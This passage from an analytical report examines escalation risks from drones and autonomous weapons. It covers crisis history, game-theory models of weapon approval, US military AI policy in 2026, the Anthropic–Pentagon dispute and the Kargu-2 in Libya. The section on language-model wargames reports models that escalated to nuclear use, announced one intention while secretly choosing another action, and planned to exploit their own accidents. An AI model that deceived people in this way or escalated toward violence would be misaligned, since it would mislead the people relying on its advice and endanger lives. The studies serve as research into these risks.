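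Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. This suggests that officers see an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious even if nobody dies. The players and officers were all on the American side, and civilian leaders may weigh public opinion more heavily. Lin-Greenberg also warns that repeated losses could wear out a government's patience. In another of his games, he found that leaders may be more willing to shoot at drones because they expect little retaliation.

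The contrast appears in real crises too. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. "We had nobody in the drone," he said. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the outcome to the aircraft being a drone, though a president reluctant to start a war might have held back anyway.

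India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time in May 2025. India blamed Pakistan for an attack in Kashmir that had killed 26 people, and on 7 May struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. Over the next few days each side sent drones and loitering munitions across the border. India said Pakistan had launched 300 to 400 drones in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Harops, Israeli loitering munitions related to the Harpy, and India said it had knocked out an air-defence radar at Lahore. On 10 May the two countries struck each other's air bases and other military sites with heavier weapons, then agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

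Lin-Greenberg argues in a later book, discussed in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". The exchange in 2025 fits this description, since both governments found ways to attack without using their most powerful weapons. But having more intermediate options can also make it easier to escalate. The drones may have given leaders a way to respond without killing many people, or they may have exposed air defences and prepared the way for the missiles. One crisis is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations, particularly as crewed jets and missiles had been involved from the first day.

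### Losing a drone and killing by mistake

These cases are reassuring about what happens when a drone is shot down, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when a drone attacks. When Iran shot down the Global Hawk, the United States lost a machine, and Trump could weigh its price against the lives that retaliation would take. When a Magpie kills six technicians, their government has lost people, and it may not care that nobody was aboard the drone. Lin-Greenberg's findings suggest a harsher response in that case, because his players retaliated with force when people on their own side died.

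| What carried out the attack | Victim loses a machine | Victim loses people |
|---|---|---|
| People, on purpose | Iran 2019; Lin-Greenberg's drone teams | Turkey, November 2015; his crewed-aircraft teams |
| An autonomous weapon, by mistake | No close test | Lamparth and colleagues, from the attacker's side only |

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of how people respond to a mistaken killing. It placed 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, in a simulated crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised the American president on whether and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon to protect an aircraft carrier group. They then learned that the president had used it and that it had misfired, killing members of China's maritime militia. About 65 per cent of the teams that had made de-escalatory choices before the misfire chose aggressive actions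 afterwards, compared with 94 per cent of those that had already been aggressive.

The experts knew that the militia members had been killed by accident because their own side had made the mistake. A team playing China would have had to guess whether the killings were deliberate. The teams responded differently depending on whether the scenario described China as seeking escalation or the status quo, so whether a misfire leads to a wider war may depend as much on what the attacker does next as on what the victim does.

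Victims have sometimes accepted that an attack was a mistake. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan, killing nobody. India took two days to admit the launch, first blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. Other victims have rejected the explanation and still held back. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said its planners had misidentified the building. Chinese officials did not believe this, but China responded by protesting and breaking off talks. Iran also said the American warship Vincennes had shot down an airliner deliberately, but it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq two weeks later.

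An apology alone may change a victim's mind very little, because a deliberate attacker can apologise too. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the Magpie's strike was deliberate. It expects an apology after 95 per cent of accidents and after 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. Once the apology arrives, Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14 per cent

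Now suppose the attacker grounds all its Magpies, which the victim expects after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. By the same rule, this step alone would reduce the victim's suspicion from 20 to about 3 per cent. Grounding the Magpies is more persuasive because an attacker in the middle of an offensive could hardly do without them. For the same reason, a government that relies on its autonomous weapons will be slow to ground them.

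### Language models in the leader's chair

Researchers have also had language models, the software behind chatbots, play leaders in simulated crises. These games are relevant to how leaders interpret an attack and decide what to do, because their advisers might use such software to summarize an enemy's behaviour or propose a response. The Magpie itself contains no language model and isn't used to decide whether to start a war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that defence planners will rely on brittle recommendations whose reasoning they can't inspect.

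The best-known early study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and ran each set-up ten times. In each run, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers escalated the worst.

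Lamparth and colleagues compared models with their human experts in the Taiwan Strait game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, while the newer GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed. Describing all of them as strict pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their choices. A staff that used such a model to rehearse how a particular foreign leader might react would learn little about that leader.

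In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played against itself.

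| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in open-ended games, but every time the scenario set a time limit.

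Payne's study is unusually relevant to unintended attacks because it also included accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew this had happened. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. They twice turned a final choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war, once from a final nuclear warning and once from an expanded nuclear campaign. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Some models treated their own accidents as opportunities. One reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and that it could exploit this. A human leader could reason the same way, and a victim who suspects this has another reason to doubt an apology.

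The percentages are weak evidence of how often a government advised by these models would use nuclear weapons. The games were contests with winners, some scenarios included a warning to a player that its opportunity might not return, and no human players faced the same choices for comparison. Payne points out that nobody proposes to let these models make nuclear decisions. League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar game between two nuclear-armed states, and they say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of the escalation remains unknown.

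Simple changes in how people use a model can alter its behaviour considerably. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B, a small model whose makers had done less to train it against harmful answers, to repeat part of Rivera's experiment, with ten simulations for each change. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks.

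Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They show that a model's escalation score can change with the set-up, but they tested only one model in one scenario. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that always advised surrender would have scored very well.

Restraint can also be bad advice. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game in which a team playing China attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups when an AI-run American council signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation. The team backed down against a human council that seemed readier to fight. The China team consisted of Americans, and this was again a single comparison. Similarly, in Payne's open-ended games, opponents learned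 that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and it lost every time.

### The 1983 false alarm

People who warn about fast machines usually assume that human delay helps to prevent war. CNAS (2021), for example, argues that if combat outpaces human control, people might lose the ability to manage escalation and find it harder to end a war. The most commonly cited evidence that delay helps is a Soviet false alarm.

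Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. He also said he had not been sure. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

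A program that passed on every warning above a set level of confidence would have passed on this one. Petrov decided quickly, before the radars could have settled the matter, so delay alone did not prevent a mistake. He got it right because he could compare the report with his own idea of what an American attack would look like, which did not depend on the satellite system. A different officer in the same few minutes might have trusted the screen, as crews have done in air defence. Petrov also could not have launched anything himself. His superiors would still have had to believe the warning, seek other evidence and decide to fire, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war.

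Petrov's case is famous partly because it ended well, and lessons drawn only from such cases are biased. Payne makes the same point about the belief that a taboo prevents the use of nuclear weapons, because historians can observe only the crises that ended without nuclear war. If they had counted 20 equally serious false alarms, none of which led to war, the chance of war per alarm could still be as high as 14 per cent by the method that testers use for weapons. Even that limit is too optimistic, because the method assumes that any failure would be recorded, and few historians might survive a general nuclear war to record it.

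The record of conventional wars includes crises in which people had time to check a report and used it badly. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a torpedo attack by North Vietnamese boats, two days after a real one. Historians now generally agree that the second attack never happened and that the crews had misread their radar and sonar. Within hours, the commander on the scene cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. Later messages sounded more confident. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam that night, and three days later Congress authorized him to use force in the region. The doubts had time to reach Washington, but officials there were looking for confirmation of the attack and believed they had found it.

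## How competition and war change the approval rules

Every safeguard between a weapon's design and its use takes time, including legal reviews, tests and an operator's chance to refuse a shot. A state may accept the delay in peacetime but reject it once a rival seems to be moving faster. The United States reopened several of its rules in 2026, and officials gave the pace of war and competitors' progress as main reasons.

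### Why caution may be unstable

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep their checks on autonomous weapons or remove them. Removing the checks lets a state field new weapons sooner and lets those weapons fire sooner. In the table, A's result comes first in each cell and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps its checks | B removes its checks |
|---|---|---|
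| A keeps its checks | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A removes its checks | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by removing its checks whatever B does. If B keeps its checks, A gains a lead in speed and gets 4 instead of 3. If B removes them, A avoids defeat and gets 2 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both remove their checks and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which neither state can escape by changing only its own policy.

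Officials make the same argument without the numbers. The Congressional Research Service reports that some senior American defence leaders think the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made decisions faster than American teams of people and machines, "even if they're bad". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes Work's question as an example of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure.

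### What if hasty weapons fail?

The table is based on the assumption that removing checks makes weapons faster without making them worse. Horowitz doubts that armed forces would accept less reliable weapons in exchange for speed. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about changes to Directive 3000.09, because he trusts the military to put reliability first. On this view, an unreliable weapon brings no advantage, so the incentive to remove checks is weaker than it appears in the table.

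The same model can include the objection. Let *f* be what a state loses when its own hastily approved weapons fail, for example by wasting attacks or killing friendly troops. A state that removes checks then gets 4 − *f* against a cautious opponent and 2 − *f* against a hasty one, while a state that keeps them still gets 3 and 0, respectively.

| Cost of failures (*f*) | Removing checks against a cautious opponent (keeping them brings 3) | Removing checks against a hasty opponent (keeping them brings 0) | Best policy |
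|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | Remove them whatever the other side does |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Do what the other side does |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Keep them whatever the other side does |

Horowitz in effect argues that *f* is high. If he is right, states will keep the checks out of self-interest. At middling values of *f*, each state prefers caution as long as it expects caution from the other, so the outcome depends on what each believes about its opponent. A government that wrongly believes its rival has dropped its checks will drop its own, and the rival will then have a real reason to do the same.

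Even a high *f* leaves out some of the harm. If A's rushed weapons make an accidental war more likely, both states bear the harm, but A has no reason to hold back because of B's share. Each state will therefore be less careful than would be best for the two together. In wartime, a government that is losing may also value a small lead in speed far more than it fears a few failures.

Armed forces have rushed weapons into use before, and their own people have died as a result. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes killed 30 American service members during its development. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that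 meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. Nobody in the programme wanted an unreliable aircraft, but its managers were working to a known deadline without knowing the new aircraft's accident rate.

Scharre concludes that an armed force can be slow to adopt a technology and still skip the testing that would have found the fault. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

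Scharre nevertheless rejects the phrase "arms race". The political scientist Michael Wallace defines an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, above 10 per cent a year and sometimes as much as 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. That figure is now old. In January 2026 President Trump called for a defence budget of $1.5 trillion for the following year, about 50 per cent more than the current one, though only part of it would pay for autonomy. China's announced budget has been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which is below Wallace's threshold, but many analysts think the official figure is incomplete.

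A leader who tells the public that the country is in a race also gives the opponent reason to expect haste, which affects the middle row of the table. Scharre therefore advises governments to avoid describing the competition as a race and to show that they are spending money on testing, which is more convincing than a statement because it is costly.

### Three American documents

In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Hegseth called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back", as KJZZ reported, and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He told officials to write a right to "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and he set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. A directive, not a statute, requires senior review, but it leaves waivers to the deputy secretary, so it is unclear whether the board could waive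 the review.

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures the armed forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the text, which the Pentagon has not published. The doctrine describes current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also repeats the competition argument, that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

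Doctrine guides commanders and their staffs but does not approve weapons. An offensive weapon that chose its own targets under human monitoring would be a supervised autonomous weapon and would still need senior review under the 2023 directive. If the AI only started some earlier step, such as sending a surveillance drone to take a closer look, the directive might not apply. The passages Bloomberg quotes do not specify which actions the drafters meant.

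The same document warns that staffs "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. It says AI-assisted decisions need "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This may well be true of its newer software, though the Phalanx has long selected and struck targets on its own by following fixed rules.

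Trump signed the third document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. In it, he blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He also requires these systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that he kept the previous administration's language on human accountability but dropped its layers of review before deployment. In the journal's reading, the memorandum treats speed and safety as "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". Without a gate before deployment, testers may find a weapon's faults only after troops have begun to rely on it.

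Some of the definitions are stricter than the document's tone suggests. "Controllability" means being able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". The hypothetical Magpie has no radio link, so nobody can do either after launch. If it used AI and the Pentagon applied the definition to each munition in flight, the Army could not field it. Officials could avoid that result by applying the definition to the whole fleet, which they can monitor afterwards and correct with a software update. "Robustness" includes performing well outside intended conditions, which is the hardest thing to show in tests.

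### The overdue directive

NSPM-11's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon had not published a new text. People outside the government therefore do not know whether officials have finished the update or what it changes.

The president's instructions give the drafters wide discretion. The drafters must ensure the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", follow the memorandum's general policy and review the directive every year. The instructions do not mention senior review, its exemptions or the standard of appropriate human judgment. Either a strict or a loose directive could satisfy the order to respect the chain of command, because a commander can lawfully authorize a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

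Small Wars Journal expected the Pentagon to relax its requirements for non-lethal and lower-risk systems while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". The second half of that forecast is based on a misunderstanding, because the 2023 text contains no such requirement. CSIS, by contrast, wants the Pentagon to tighten its rules by treating the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This could bring some decision-support systems under the policy for the first time, and it would add to the reviewers' work, which the administration wants to reduce.

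Annual review could help either side. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months, which is a fair reason to review it often. But a rule that officials can loosen every year restrains them less than one they expect to keep. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Hegseth in a letter what the new version would include, but had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him.

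Congress could write some of the rules into law. The Senate's version of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027 would forbid the armed forces from letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to NOTUS, it would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports on incidents with autonomous weapons. The phrase about human judgment is the directive's best known, but the bill does not define it. The incident reports may be more useful, because they would give legislators evidence they now lack.

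### Project Agincourt and combat as a test

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He cited Ukraine as proof that forces must adapt their systems as fast as the battlefield changes (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). An interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

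The team is trying out what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition". Troops, engineers and companies work together to change systems quickly, and front-line commands control more of the money and make more of the decisions. Exercises and, when possible, combat show which systems should be expanded. West and Strasiser wrote in an October letter, quoted by MeriTalk, that their systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

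Testing drones in combat answers one of the main complaints about military testing, that test ranges are too unlike war. It also creates conditions in which the self-interest argument could hold, because a drone that fails in front of the troops who need it will lose its funding. But some failures are hard to detect in combat. A unit knows when a drone misses an enemy gun, but it may never find out that a drone struck a farmer's truck two valleys away. If units report only confirmed hits, a munition that attacks readily will look better than one that doesn't attack when its target identification is uncertain.

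The plan is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 directive. Under the directive, experiments do not count as fielding but operational use of a prototype does, so the services should complete senior review before they try a non-exempt autonomous weapon in combat, unless it has a waiver. One sentence in the updated directive could reverse this by treating combat trials as experiments. The services would then use the weapon against the enemy, and expose nearby civilians to it, before the three officials had seen the results that the second gate requires.

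The command's legal basis is still uncertain. The National Law Review explains that the president can create a combatant command under existing law if he notifies Congress, but that its commander needs Senate confirmation and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with somewhat weaker purchasing powers. That command would also have its own authority to run operational tests, and because it would be buying the weapons it tests, it would have a reason to pass them.

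In a memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee and 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over the committees on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so the nominee would face a Democratic-controlled Senate. Jack Reed, one of the three senators who criticized the Pentagon's AI governance in September, is likely to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

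### Reversing the burden of proof

The counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September is the clearest example of a rule changing while every review stays in place. Ordinarily, the people who want a weapon have to show that it is safe enough, and the weapon is held up if reviewers do nothing. Under the memo, delay counts as an operational risk. An official who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

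Other provisions also aim to speed up approval. ExecutiveGov lists a reciprocity rule, under which an approval or test result from one service or federal agency must speed up decisions elsewhere about the same threat. Each obstacle gets an owner and a deadline. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force keeps a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and safety measures. Sharing data probably makes decisions better as well as faster, provided reviewers notice when a system tested at a desert base is about to go to one beside an airport.

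A simple model shows what happens to a reviewer's incentives. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that a system is unsafe. Approving an unsafe system costs the reviewer *A*, in blame or in conscience, and holding up a safe one costs *D*. Approval is the better choice when *pA* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

*p* < *D* / (*A* + *D*)

If *A* is 9 and *D* is 1, the reviewer approves only systems with less than a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. The memo raises *D*, because delay now brings paperwork and attention from superiors. The threshold rises to 25 per cent at *D* = 3 and 50 per cent at *D* = 9, although the reviewer's evidence and legal duties stay the same.

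Whether this is an improvement depends on the old value of *D*. Troops without a defence suffer from delay, while reviewers seldom do. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. If reviewers had been ignoring such losses, the old threshold was too strict. But an official who says no now has extra work, which has little to do with the merits of the system. Hegseth could have balanced this by also requiring a signed explanation for every risky approval.

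Hegseth issued a corrected copy on 5 November. It requires officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Vincent reports that it also removes references to a deputy general counsel responsible for such programmes and a sentence about that lawyer helping to coordinate a "fielding review". The deletion may only correct an organizational chart, since a footnote presents it as a change of wording about one post. But it means that completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel's office through the legal adviser to the task force, a body whose main purpose is to get counter-drone systems into use.

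The memo leaves many rules unchanged. According to the Pentagon's press release, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, it does not change the rules for operating counter-drone systems, including the statute on protecting certain sites inside the United States, and does not authorize anyone to break the law or compromise safety. Weapons must still go through the legal review. The memo also does not amend Directive 3000.09, so a counter-drone weapon that needed senior review before still needs it.

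Operators of these weapons still have to tell a hostile drone from a friendly one. In February 2026, according to members of Congress, the military shot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser near the Texas border. A faster approval process leaves less time to ask how two agencies will recognize each other's aircraft, though it does not cause such mistakes by itself.

### The case for speed and the reply

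The administration argues that speed and responsibility are compatible. Trump's memorandum says public trust in the armed forces rests on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" and makes commanders answerable for how their units use AI. It also claims that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a statement to reporters that a planned network of AI agents would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

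This argument has some merit. Soldiers die when slow reviews leave them without a working defence, and an old weapon kept in service during a review may be less accurate than its replacement. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could prevent some errors, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to check. They spoke after a strike on a school in Iran, which NOTUS reports may have been caused by outdated data. A quick automated check might have caught that kind of error when a tired analyst did not.

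Critics think too little has been done to back up the promises. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal, which is friendlier to the policy, also finds that the policy's civil liberties protections have no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty. Gallego told NOTUS of a broader fear, that killing and going to war will become easier if AI takes people out of the decision to attack.

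The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of responsibility. A commander who must answer for a mistaken attack has a reason to be careful, but also needs to know such things as how often the software confuses a school bus with a troop carrier. Tests and reviews provide that knowledge beforehand. If a faster process saves time by cutting tests, rather than waiting and duplicated paperwork, it can keep the commander responsible in the Pentagon's sense but unable to prevent the error.

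### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If a government weakens its own checks, a company that supplies the technology might provide another. Anthropic, whose model Claude was in use on the Pentagon's classified networks, tried to get a contract that ruled out using the model in fully autonomous weapons and in the surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed to use Claude in any way it considered lawful.

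The dispute became public in February 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. AP describes that designation as meant to protect national security systems against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different procurement law, while it considered the company's challenge. Neither interim order settled whether the government may punish a supplier for the terms it asks for.

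The government did not fully stop working with Anthropic after their public break. In June, Bloomberg still described the company as a provider to the classified networks, including for operations in Iran. Small Wars Journal referred to an arrangement under which the National Security Agency works with Anthropic engineers to evaluate and secure commercial models. The government has called Anthropic a danger but continues to use its product, presumably because the product is hard to replace.

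NSPM-11 then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier can still refuse to sell, but it can no longer expect to switch a model off when it disapproves of an operation. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year.

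The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but nobody elected Amodei, and a unit in combat can't wait while a company interprets its terms of service. An adversary might also exploit any switch the company kept. But Anthropic wanted limits that both parties would know in advance, not the power to approve individual missions. A supplier is also often the first to learn how its model fails.

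The case suggests that suppliers may not be able to restrain a military, because competitors can replace a company that refuses. Within about a day of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. The contract terms it published bar the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Such a limit adds little because the Pentagon writes that policy and can change it.

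A supplier also sees little of what happens on a classified network, and language models don't guide most weapons. The Magpie's maker might be a defence contractor that doesn't want to restrict its only customer. Companies can probably contribute more as sources of evidence, by telling reviewers plainly where a model is unreliable. Anthropic did so publicly, but the threat of losing contracts will make other firms more hesitant to follow.

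### China and Britain

American officials tend to describe their rivals as unconstrained. NSPM-11 accuses competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If American leaders believe this, they have a reason to be hasty, by the logic of the middle row in the earlier table, so it matters whether the accusation is true.

Chinese military writing is more divided than the accusation implies. Scharre cites Chinese scholars, including Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College in 2016, who foresaw a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. These scholars present it as a change that armed forces must prepare for, but it would also mean losing control. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military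 AI and found that the writers counted untrustworthy systems among the obstacles to using it. An article in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned in July 2025 that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately, and called for research on the ethical and legal problems.

These texts show that Chinese officers and scholars know about the danger and can discuss it openly, but not what the Chinese military requires of a weapon before fielding it. An author can call for human control in a journal while engineers elsewhere work to remove the delay it causes, as happens in the United States. Chinese readers of the Pentagon's April doctrine would face the same difficulty, because the doctrine contains both a forecast of completely autonomous systems and a warning against relying on AI too much.

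Britain is also under pressure to move faster, and has responded mainly by connecting its forces. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion. It would link sensors, commanders and weapons so that, for example, a ship or satellite could find a target and a jet, drone or cyber unit could attack it. The Army tried out an early version, called Asgard, with troops in Estonia in 2025.

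The British government maintains that people will remain involved in decisions to use force, but it has declined to be more specific. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged it to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, and the government refused. A targeting web would mostly consist of decision-support systems, which British rules on dependable AI do cover, but the web could leave so little time for each decision that the person involved can only agree. The published policy sets no minimum time for examining a proposed target, so a British officer could have thirty minutes or thirty seconds, depending on how commanders use the web.

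## How autonomy has been used in recent wars

Armed forces have used automated weapons and targeting software in Libya, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran under conditions that no test range could reproduce. The evidence is uneven because much of it comes from manufacturers, anonymous officials or the opposing side.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

News reports have often described Libya in 2020 as the place where an autonomous weapon first killed a person. The claim comes from two paragraphs in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The UN-recognized Government of National Accord, which Turkey supported, was fighting forces allied with the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel, which monitored an arms embargo, wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. Some of the drones were remotely piloted combat drones. Others were loitering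 munitions, including the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor Turkish drone that the panel called a lethal autonomous weapon.

According to the panel, these weapons were set to attack without a data link to an operator. In that mode, software would search for, select and strike a target. But the panel wrote that combat drones *or* autonomous weapons had carried out the attacks, which would be true even if the piloted drones had carried out all of them. The two paragraphs do not name any victim of a Kargu-2 or describe a particular strike by one. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

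An article in The Verge misread the panel's report and made the case look stronger than it was. The article said that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drone attacks, but in the panel's report those words describe the losses of Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which the drones were destroying. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints the article in its online casebook.

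According to the same article, a person can fly the Kargu-2 manually or let it steer itself by machine vision, so finding one on a battlefield does not show how it was used. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone could not attack until an operator had chosen the target, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. To prove an autonomous killing, investigators would need something like the drone's log, showing that software had selected the target, and evidence of who died in that strike.

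The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that had reached the government's side, but did not name the state responsible for the transfer. The Harpy is autonomous by design, so an autonomous weapon may well have been present in Libya in 2020 even if the Kargu-2 did not operate autonomously.

Nothing is publicly known about who approved the use of either weapon or what limits they set. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so the treaty did not oblige it to carry out a weapons legal review. The panel treated Turkey's delivery of the Kargu-2 as a breach of the embargo. No Kargu-2 attack in Libya is on record as either mistaken or correct.

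### Jamming in Ukraine

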